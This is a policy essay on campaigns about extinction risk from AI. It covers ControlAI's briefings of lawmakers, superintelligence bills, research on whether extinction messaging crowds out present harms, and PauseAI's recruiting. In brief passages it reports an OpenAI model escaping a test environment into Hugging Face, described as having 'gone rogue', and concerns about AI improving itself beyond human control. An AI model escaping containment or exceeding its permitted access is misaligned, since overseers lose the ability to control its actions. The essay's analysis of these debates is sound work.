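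The staff explain what superintelligence is, how AI that builds better AI could produce it, why it might cause extinction and what it would take to prevent it. They then ask the lawmaker to sign a statement, which lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, reproduces in full. It has three parts:

- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
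- Specialised AI helps growth, innovation and public services, but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.
- Britain can have the benefits and limit the risks if it delivers on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

The campaign's statement mentions extinction first, but only as something that eminent people have said. The signatories themselves say that superintelligence threatens security, and they ask the government only to keep a promise. A cautious backbencher could defend all of this to a party whip. So the campaign leads with extinction in the meeting, then gives the lawmaker a text that relies heavily on national security and economic growth.

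By August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reported more than 400 lawmakers briefed across four countries, and gave the numbers of supporters in two of them. lgonza collected the table's briefing figures in May 2026.

| Country | Briefings | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | more than 160 meetings | more than 125 |
| Canada | about 100 lawmakers | more than 30 |
| United States | 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices | no figure |
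| Germany | no separate figure | no figure |

In the first three months of the British campaign, just over one in three of the lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed agreed to support it. By May 2026 the rate was 48.5%. The rate excludes lawmakers who already supported the campaign when their meeting began and those who signed by email without a meeting. If each of the 160 meetings was with one undecided lawmaker, that rate would produce about 78 signatures. ControlAI had 125, so several dozen people probably signed without needing a briefing to change their minds.

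The rate also excludes lawmakers who ignored the email. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about AI and extinction are likely to be more open to the subject than their colleagues, so ControlAI cannot expect to win the support of half of parliament by briefing the rest.

### Whether lawmakers lack information or need persuading

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, thinks campaigners have misjudged the obstacles they face. According to Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence, the risk of extinction or what preventing it would involve. He divides the work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest stage because lawmakers want to stay alive like everyone else, while the other three are hard. Many lawmakers who want to help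 have little power, so the staff have to find something that each of them can do.

Alfour argues that most AI policy organisations act as if the difficulty were persuasion. He says they worry about respectability and the Overton window, the range of policies that people in politics treat as acceptable. Before his organisation began its campaign, many experts told him that politicians could not hear about extinction, and some advised him to talk about current issues instead. By February 2026 the organisation had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and 112 had signed on to the campaign, which he takes as proof that the experts were wrong.

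He is right that talk of extinction does not end conversations with politicians, since 112 of them signed a text that opens with it. But ControlAI's history suggests that the method mattered as well as the message. The organisation began with short campaigns that covered extinction among other issues, including deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act. It then concentrated on superintelligence and extinction, at first by traditional methods, and Alfour says the results were unclear. They noticeably improved only after it adopted the Direct Institutional Plan. This does not show how well the same staff would have done with the same number of briefings about cyberattacks.

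ControlAI could test which opening wins more signatures by randomly assigning lawmakers to hear first about either extinction or a more familiar danger, then asking all of them to sign the same text. With 80 lawmakers in each group and about half of them signing, the test would detect only a large advantage for either opening, because the two signing rates would have to differ by about 15 percentage points to rule out chance with 95% confidence.

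Others give the opposite advice, that campaigners should build up to their real aim. *tlevin's Shortform* argues that a radical proposal can make the person proposing it and their allies look unreasonable, whereas a small success is hard to reverse and makes the next step look smaller. It says the more effective people in Washington look for small wins that are worth having in themselves. tlevin admits knowing of little systematic evidence on either side.

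Alfour's and tlevin's positions conflict less than they seem to, because Alfour is mainly defending a message and tlevin is mainly criticising demands. The British statement gives an alarming reason for a modest request, so its success shows that lawmakers will tolerate the reason. It does not show that they would accept a radical request, or that making one would not harm other organisations.

Alfour's confidence about persuasion is harder to accept. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* agrees with him that many organisations censor themselves, but says people become convinced through repetition, which funders mistake for wasted effort. If so, a lawmaker who signs after one meeting may be informed without being convinced. A reader of Alfour's essay made a similar objection, distinguishing "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such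 as passing a law that costs companies a lot of money. Information might be enough to get a lawmaker to sign a statement, but they would need to believe the argument to pass such a law. Alfour replied that he wants a series of public actions, each more difficult and important than the last. That is a reasonable way to settle the matter, since anyone can check how far along the series his supporters have gone.

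### What the signatures have led to

Another reader of the essay counted only 35 MPs among the 112 signatories and looked up five of those MPs. One had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing on AI or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres' effect on the climate. Five is a tiny sample, and a web search misses much of what MPs do. Still, the results fit what Struckman and Kupiec learned about the pause letter, whose signatories often cared more about some other AI risk than the one in the text.

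By May there were 93 signatories in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. lgonza compared the campaign with eight other British ones and concluded that it was among the fastest, with about three staff working on parliament. The essay discloses that its writers belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and the ranking depends on who is counted. Zero Hour, a climate and nature campaign, gained the support of 192 MPs in about five and a half years, or 35 a year. ControlAI gained about 46 in 16 months, which is the same rate. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year. Both of those campaigns took up issues that MPs already knew well, so matching Zero Hour's rate with an unfamiliar issue is respectable but not exceptional.

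Some signatories have done more than sign. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In one, a peer urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The same peer described a lifelong interest in the subject that began with a book, so the briefings may not have been what made this peer an advocate.

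In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from three parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on possible causes, including the development of superintelligence. It covers large-scale disruption of infrastructure, serious damage to national security and severe harm to human life, so legislators can support it without agreeing about extinction.

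The most demanding step so far came on 8 September 2026, when Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because parliament gives them so little time.

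The letter is the best evidence that tlevin's worry does not apply to these lawmakers, since nearly as many people in Westminster put their names to the more radical demand as to the modest one. But the refusal matters more to the outcome, because in Britain the government largely decides which bills pass, and ControlAI has mostly met people outside it. lgonza found records of 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between a minister and ControlAI.

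In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence on 23 September 2026, along with a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. ControlAI had been briefing Congress for more than a year by then, but IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributes the new interest to incidents in which AI models had "gone rogue", especially an attack that followed from an OpenAI test. News reports of such attacks also inform lawmakers, and they come from a source that isn't promoting a campaign.

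### Whether lawmakers also hear from voters

ControlAI says on its website that lawmakers support the campaign partly because they have received thousands of messages from the public. In Britain the effect seems to have been small. lgonza reports that subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, and that these led directly to an estimated five to ten signatures. That is at least a thousand emails per signature, compared with about two briefings per signature.

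Emails may do more to keep a supportive lawmaker interested than to win over a new one, but nobody has measured this. Keeping their interest could matter a good deal, because lawmakers have limited time and tend to spend it on what their voters raise. In lgonza's comparison, the campaign that most clearly ended in a law was run by Friends of the Earth, and it had strong public support as well as signatures. From 2005, the campaign got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs about climate change, and 412 MPs signed a motion. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch, and the bill became law in 2008.

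*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* therefore recommends different messages for lawmakers and the public. It credits ControlAI with persuading parliamentarians by talking about extinction, but argues that the public pressure behind them has to start from harms people already care about. The difficulty is that an MP who is briefed on extinction but receives emails about data centres may conclude that voters want action on data centres. ControlAI instead asks the public to write about superintelligence too. It says that in its American work it refuses to support policies that leave extinction risk untouched, such as moratoriums on data centres.

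### Burnham's warning of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point. He meant the moment when AI systems could improve themselves without human direction, in ways people might not understand or be able to control. He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to make this the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

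Loss of control was the lead message. In the Prime Minister's Office's official account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham combined it with two other security threats: a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions' computers, which he said the attackers had carried out with AI tools, and misuse of AI by "bad actors". He also spoke of better healthcare, good jobs and growth. The account does not mention extinction, or everyday harms such as misinformation, bias, harm to children and job losses.

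Supporters of gradual introduction could say that the subject reached the top of government only after someone removed the alarming word. Alfour could answer that a prime minister was now warning about machines escaping control, a subject experts had told him was unmentionable. ControlAI has some claim to influence, because the letter asking Burnham to use the G20 presidency came shortly before he promised at the United Nations to do so. But Burnham had other reasons to act. The government's AI Security Institute had written to him that AI capabilities might outpace people's ability to oversee them, though it remained "highly uncertain". Self reports in *Burnham* (2026) that the institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing,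 and the attack had forced his government to take some services offline.

His demands were also much milder than those in the September letter. He proposed four international "guardrails": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from people who would misuse it. The government also announced an amendment to the cybersecurity bill that Sobel had tried to amend in March, but in this one it promises to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

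Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign a compact at their summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Even if every member signed, the compact's principle of human control could mean two things. Someone who thinks nobody can control superintelligence would read it as a prohibition, while a company could read it as permission to continue with better monitoring. Lawmakers who support a ban would need to get the prohibition written into the text.

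## Checking whether one AI risk crowds out another

Critics have argued since 2023 that people who hear about AI mainly as a threat to human survival may pay less attention to the harm it already does. Some people who fear extinction make the reverse complaint, that talk of bias and deepfakes distracts from the larger danger. If either is right, a campaigner who cares about both kinds of risk has to decide which one to give less attention.

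### The charge in both directions

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied to the extinction statement on the day it came out. They accepted that extreme risks from future systems belong in the conversation but thought these "should not dominate it", mainly because they saw existing harms as more urgent. They argued that existing systems were already doing harm and would worsen inequality, whereas they believed most signatories expected runaway AI to need a further scientific advance.

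*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how crowding out would happen. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose priorities. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so attention tends to collect around one subject. Remedies for different risks may also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models makes sense if the danger is an AI that escapes human control, but it could make it harder to keep AI systems transparent or to prevent monopolies.

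All of this is plausible, but it doesn't show which subject loses attention when extinction gains it. It could be algorithmic bias or something unrelated to AI. Richards and colleagues themselves list climate change, pandemics and migration among the possibilities.

The charge that talk of extinction crowds out other AI risks returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who blindly believe those who warn of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic destabilisation. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, named fraud, sexual images of children, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes as dangers that need urgent legislation. He also cited Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who thinks claims about existential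 threats may create a convenient smokescreen for these dangers, intentionally or not.

Ball also complains that stories about rogue machines draw attention away from the careless companies that are to blame. When an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and into the data platform Hugging Face, many reports said it had "gone rogue". According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, safeguards had been turned off and the engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. But someone who fears extinction could accept Mitchell's whole account, because careless companies are part of what they fear. Campaigners can avoid the problem Ball describes by saying who left the safeguards off.

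Critics often add that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful. But people at these companies have also argued that such talk distracts from current harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, argued that current problems deserve full attention. So we can't judge the distraction argument by which side the industry is on.

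Yudkowsky has made the reverse complaint, that modern issues too small to kill everyone derailed the effort to stop AI from doing so. Someone who thinks bias is the real problem will want an AI without bias, and a company could supply one and keep working towards superintelligence. Money and talented people might also move to the smaller problem.

Brauner and Chan, who volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect its signatures, answered the original charge in 2023. Their article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* argues that present harms and extinction risk share root causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI behave exactly as they intend. For example, a system meant to allocate health care by need used past spending as a proxy for need, so it discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. Another cause is competition with little accountability.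 For the sake of efficiency, the Dutch tax authority relied on AI risk profiles that led it to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud.

Brauner and Chan propose four remedies for both problems: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects. They concede that work on the two problems sometimes differs. They show that one law could reduce both risks, which is useful to anyone who wants AI regulated but less useful to someone who wants superintelligence banned, since none of the four remedies would ban it. We also can't learn where people's attention goes from an argument about root causes.

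### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 to test whether such narratives draw attention away from immediate harms. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

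Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the subject matter would differ between the groups that read them.

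Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated AI's capability to cause each outcome, the outcome's likelihood within ten years, and its impact if it happened. The table shows the effect of the headlines about catastrophe.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
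| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

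The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, the ratings of those risks should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks in the table are increases, most of them too small to tell from chance, and one is a decrease.

 

The decrease came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just missing the significance threshold after adjustment. The decrease did not recur in the third experiment, where the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The paper's title is therefore a little too firm, though Hoes and Gilardi's statement in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction is fair.

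In the third experiment, all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, so perhaps many participants weren't picturing everyone's death when they rated existential harms.

A more basic limitation of the ratings is that a participant can score both bias and catastrophe at nine out of ten when a questionnaire asks about them separately. Critics worry about what people think of unprompted and what they do with limited time. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded rankings, support for AI policies and whether people signed a petition, which would come closer to measuring this, but their short article analyses only capability, likelihood and impact.

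The participants answered soon after reading five headlines, so the experiments can't show what years of such headlines would do, or how they would affect budgets, newsrooms or legislative time. Hoes was appropriately cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

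Two further gaps matter to a campaigner. The experiments did not test a combined message, because no group read about both kinds of risk. One group read only about immediate harms, but the article does not estimate how this affected concern about catastrophe. That estimate would test the reverse charge, and somebody could calculate it because the data are public.

### Laws, grants and public attention

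Narayanan helped make the charge in 2023 but has since said he was wrong. He separates distraction in individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy, and thinks neither has happened. In his view, people working on present harms and people working on extinction risk have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

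Swoboda and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They split the charge that talk of extinction crowds out other AI risks into four claims: that it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. They find little support for any of these. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.

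Their evidence on legislation is mostly American. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued late in the year that extinction became a mainstream subject, covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that the vetoed bill overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models. He was using one AI risk as an argument against action on another, which supports the reverse charge that other AI risks crowd out extinction risk. But Newsom also cited the burden on California's AI companies, which may have mattered more to him.

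Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who looked for signs that present harms had lost attention or money. After the spring of 2023, people searched Google for the best-known critics and organisations in AI ethics about as often as before, or more often. Copyright was a possible exception. In a simple statistical model, searches for it fell somewhat when searches for extinction risk rose, but they increased a good deal over the whole period. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction, called each piece of evidence weak.

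Grants for work on AI's present harms also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

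These figures rule out a collapse in funding, but not a smaller loss. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, and may have decided on some of these grants before the extinction statement appeared. Nobody knows how much the same groups would have received without the statement. ChatGPT made every AI issue more prominent in 2023, so present harms could have gained attention overall even if extinction risk drew some away from them.

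The international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 better supports the claim that extinction risk crowds out other AI risks. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government said that existing international and national processes were better suited to the other harms. That division of labour is reasonable, provided those processes do address those harms.

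There is little later evidence. Searches for "AI regulation" jumped in August 2025 after reports of a teenager's suicide, so the public was still interested in a present harm after more than two years of prominent warnings about extinction. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) thinks that by 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. If so, campaigners on extinction and campaigners on present harms were losing attention to economic growth rather than to each other. This is a company head's opinion, not a measurement. Researchers could better test whether one risk crowds out another by comparing the news stories, hearings and bills on each AI risk in the months before and after the surge of attention in September 2026.

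### Limited worry and limited attention

Psychologists have studied whether worries in general displace one another. Elke Weber developed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in the 1990s to explain changes in environmental concern. The hypothesis is that people can only worry so much, so a new worry displaces an old one. Early studies supported it; for example, concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008.

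The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test, since few worries have arrived so suddenly. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people rated climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, how serious it was for them and their families, the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned climate dropped from 0.145% to 0.064%.

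Other studies found the same drop in attention. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that Americans' sharing of climate links on Facebook fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, compared attention with worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less to climate change, but their worry about it did not fall. Sisco and colleagues conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

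Other results suggest that one worry can crowd out another. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) describes a study of nearly 19 million tweets, which found that tweets about climate change became rarer and less fearful when COVID-19 cases rose. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that this link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. But the people who tweeted about climate change during the pandemic may differ from those who did so before it, whereas Evensen and colleagues went back to the same respondents.

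A severe threat may even make people worry more about other threats. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,014 Ukrainians. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those whom the war had affected least. The survey took place only once, so it can't show that the war caused the difference. Anxious people may give high ratings both to the war's effect on their lives and to their worry about extreme weather.

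Błaszczyk and Dyczek also describe an experiment that tested something like a combined message. Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression alongside climate change supported climate policies less than those who read about climate change alone. A German experiment on Russia's war found no such effect. So mentioning a second threat can reduce support for action on the first, but it doesn't always.

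None of these studies was about AI. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi come closest to testing the finite pool of worry on AI risks. In them, as in most of the climate research, worry about one risk did not clearly reduce worry about another. But the climate research also suggests that worry is less likely to change than attention, which fell sharply while worry held steady. No comparable study has tracked attention to different AI risks.

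Two AI risks may also compete for attention less than a virus and the climate do. A newspaper that covers a chatbot's part in a suicide may become more willing to cover other dangers of AI. But Evensen and colleagues suspect that climate concern survived the pandemic because it had become permanent for many people. Concern about extinction from AI is much newer, so if any concern is displaced, it is more likely to be that one than concern about jobs.

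### Adding weaker arguments to a strong one

A combined message can also fail because some of its arguments are weak. People seem to average the arguments they hear instead of adding them up, so a weak argument makes a strong one less persuasive, which psychologists call the dilution effect.

*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports four experiments that tested this, each with 118 to 172 participants. Some participants read one strong argument for a proposal, and others read the same argument after three or four weaker ones. For a swimming pool renovation, the strong argument was that a new heating system would cut pollution, and the weak ones included removing scratches from the tiles. Participants then rated the proposal from 1 to 5. The last column shows people's average rating of how strong the additional arguments were, also from 1 to 5.

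| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With additional arguments | Strength of additional arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre | 3.88 | 4.22 | 3.21 |
| Railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | 2.82 |
| Swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | 2.27 |
| Health check, weak additions | 3.56 | 3.11 | 1.58 |
| Health check, moderate additions | 3.56 | 4.07 | 3.35 |

The additional arguments raised support whenever people rated them above the midpoint of 3 and lowered it whenever people rated them below. Simple averaging can't explain this, because the moderate arguments were also weaker than the strong one and should have lowered support too. Five comparisons are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a campaigner can add a second risk if the audience finds it at least moderately convincing, and should leave it out otherwise.

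Which risk weakens the case depends on the audience. Mentioning extinction could weaken a good argument about jobs for someone who finds extinction far-fetched, while a complaint about AI-generated art could make the whole case seem less serious to someone already afraid of extinction. Longer lists are riskier because they are more likely to include something the listener thinks trivial.

This may not hold for AI. The groups were small, many participants were students, and people had no strong opinions about the topics. The weaker arguments always came first. They were weak because they offered trivial benefits, whereas people who reject the extinction argument usually find it implausible. Obermaier and Koch did not test implausible arguments, and nobody seems to have tested for the dilution effect with arguments about AI risks.

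Carlini reports anecdotally in *machines of ruthless efficiency* that many reasonable researchers find the argument that AI will kill everyone so much like science fiction that they also dismiss risks that are already here or only a few years away. In the headline experiments, members of the general public who had read about catastrophe did not consistently take immediate harms less seriously. But those participants read news headlines, and a researcher who hears the full argument from a colleague has more opportunity to find fault with it. To find out whether adding extinction strengthens or weakens a message about jobs, someone would have to give one group the jobs message alone and another group the same message with extinction added, then count how many people in each group act on it.

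## Using familiar harms as a first step towards extinction risk

Campaigners who use a familiar harm as a first step towards extinction risk usually rely on one of two claims. The first is that people who join a campaign over lost jobs or deepfakes will later care about extinction. The second is that a law on a familiar harm will later expand to cover catastrophic risk, even if most of the people who campaigned for it never think about extinction. Each claim needs its own evidence, because either could be true without the other.

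### Whether recruits come round to extinction

An organiser at PauseAI Global, an international group with separate leaders from PauseAI US, used to think that people who supported a pause for any reason would eventually come to worry about extinction, just as people who become vegan for the environment usually come to share the moral concerns. Starting with other reasons seemed more efficient to the organiser than starting with extinction, because more people would listen at first. In 2025, after thinking it over for about a year, the organiser decided that this view was wrong.

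Recruiting people over other harms had been harder than expected. The organiser persuaded the people who ran Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. PauseAI also ran a few media campaigns on copyright, which attracted little attention. The organiser did not know why these efforts had failed, but thought that even success would have taken the movement in the wrong direction.

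This is weak evidence against using familiar harms as a first step. We don't know how many of the 80,000 members saw the posts, or whether a post about extinction would have done better. An artist who objects to companies training image generators on their work may want payment or a court ruling, and PauseAI was offering neither. No artists joined, so we also don't know whether joining would have led them to fear extinction.

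David Gould, a maths teacher and founding director of PauseAI Australia, later estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. He sees a real danger that PauseAI could become a general anti-AI group. To prevent this, the Australian volunteers keep their message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction, and return to it when somebody brings up data centres.

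If Gould is right, people do join over other harms, even when the group talks mainly about extinction. But this is one volunteer's impression of what he calls a "very, very small group", and it describes the members at a single moment. The half who care mainly about other harms may never change their minds, or they may be recent members who are starting to change them. Some of the other half may have joined over copyright and come to fear extinction later.

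One report of people changing their minds in a single afternoon is disputed. PauseAI's leaders wrote that after the London march of February 2026, people who had come because of current harms came to agree, of their own accord, on demanding a pause. Someone who attended the closing assembly remembered it differently. In that account, people described their concerns at tables of about eight, and one person from each table read out a list. Extinction was on several lists, but only because some people there already believed in it, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began.

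PauseAI could learn more by asking new members which AI risk worries them most and asking them again six months later. It would have to track who leaves, because if the artists drop out and the people who fear extinction stay, the share of members who fear extinction will rise even though nobody has changed their mind. It would also need to ask similar people who had not joined the same question at both times, because the news might have made them more worried too.

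The organiser who gave up on on-ramps still thinks PauseAI should protest about current events, as long as it connects them to extinction. When Google DeepMind broke commitments it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul, PauseAI protested, and presented extinction as a major reason to care in its placards, speeches and comic sketch. The organiser doubted that these commitments would decide whether humanity survives, but nobody could dispute that the company had broken them. This way, people hear about extinction from the start, so campaigners don't have to change anyone's mind later. However, some people who came because of the broken commitments will leave when they hear about extinction.

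PauseAI has not always kept to this approach. Another supporter complained that its speaker at the London march did not mention extinction.

### How many recruits would have to change their minds

Nobody has measured what share of recruits come to fear extinction, but we can work out what share would need to. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a campaign can reach 10,000 people with one message. If it leads with extinction, 2% of them join, which gives it 200 supporters who care about extinction. If it leads with jobs, 8% join, which gives it 800 supporters, none of whom care about extinction yet. The jobs message produces more supporters who care about extinction only if more than a quarter of the 800 come to care about it.

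| Lead message | Share who later come to care about extinction | Supporters who care about extinction | All supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | – | 200 | 200 |
| Jobs | 10% | 80 | 800 |
| Jobs | 25% | 200 | 800 |
| Jobs | 50% | 400 | 800 |

The break-even point is the share of people who join over extinction divided by the share who join over jobs, here 2% divided by 8%, or 25%. If the jobs message attracted twice as many people as the extinction message, half of them would have to be persuaded about extinction, while a tenth would be enough if it attracted ten times as many. Nobody in the artists' group joined, so PauseAI would have gained nothing however easy artists are to persuade. The real percentages can't be calculated from the American and British message tests, because neither reported how many people joined a campaign after each message.

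The answer changes if the campaign only needs people to support its demand, for whatever reason. The jobs message then gets more support, 800 people to 200, even if nobody changes their mind, because a signature on a petition for a pause counts the same whether the signer fears unemployment or death. But this assumes that the 800 want a pause. If only 150 do and the rest would prefer grants for retraining, the extinction message gets more support, 200 to 150.

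Some supporters also do more than others. Suppose a person who fears extinction does five times as much for the campaign as a person who worries about jobs. The extinction message then yields as much work as 1,000 supporters who worry about jobs. The jobs message yields as much as 800 if none of its recruits change their minds, and as much as 1,000 if 50 of them come to care about extinction (50 × 5 + 750 = 1,000). So only about 6% of the recruits would have to change their minds for the two messages to yield the same amount of work, instead of 25%.

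Some people will support the demand, for example by signing a petition, but never come to fear extinction, because they have already heard the argument and rejected it. In an online discussion of on-ramps, one person wrote that they would gladly join a movement about AI's visible harms but not one that focused solely on extinction. They thought the arguments for extinction risk were wrong and that a movement focused on it would help AI companies with their marketing.

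Recruits' reasons for joining matter most when a government offers a compromise. If ministers respond to a campaign for a pause by promising generous unemployment benefits, people who joined over jobs may reasonably feel they have won, while people who fear extinction would have gained nothing and would carry on campaigning. Persuading recruits to worry about extinction therefore matters more to a campaign that has to maintain pressure for years than to one that only needs signatures on a single day.

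### Whether a law widens to a different kind of risk

People who hope that laws on familiar harms will widen often give the example of Molly Russell, a British girl who died in 2017, aged 14, after seeing a lot of material about self-harm and suicide online. Her father spoke publicly about how Instagram's algorithm had pushed harmful posts, and a coroner later found that online content had contributed to her death. Newspapers first treated this as a story about children and social media, but the discussion later turned to how companies design their platforms. In 2023 Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than one app or one kind of post and which ministers can extend without a new act. Those who favour starting with familiar harms expect AI law to develop in the same way, beginning with children and chatbots and eventually covering the most powerful systems.

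The Act is certainly broad, covering more than 130 priority offences and over 100,000 services (Griffiths, *Making life safer online*, 2026). Platforms must assess in advance the risk that their users will encounter a priority offence, and take steps to prevent that. The government proposed adding two offences to the list, encouraging self-harm and cyberflashing (sending someone unwanted sexual images), and did so in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025 Debate*, 2025). Charities including the Molly Rose Foundation, which Molly's family set up, had long campaigned for stronger protections. But Ofcom, the regulator, points out that the Act already covered both offences without giving them priority, so even this change only tightened the rules on familiar harms.

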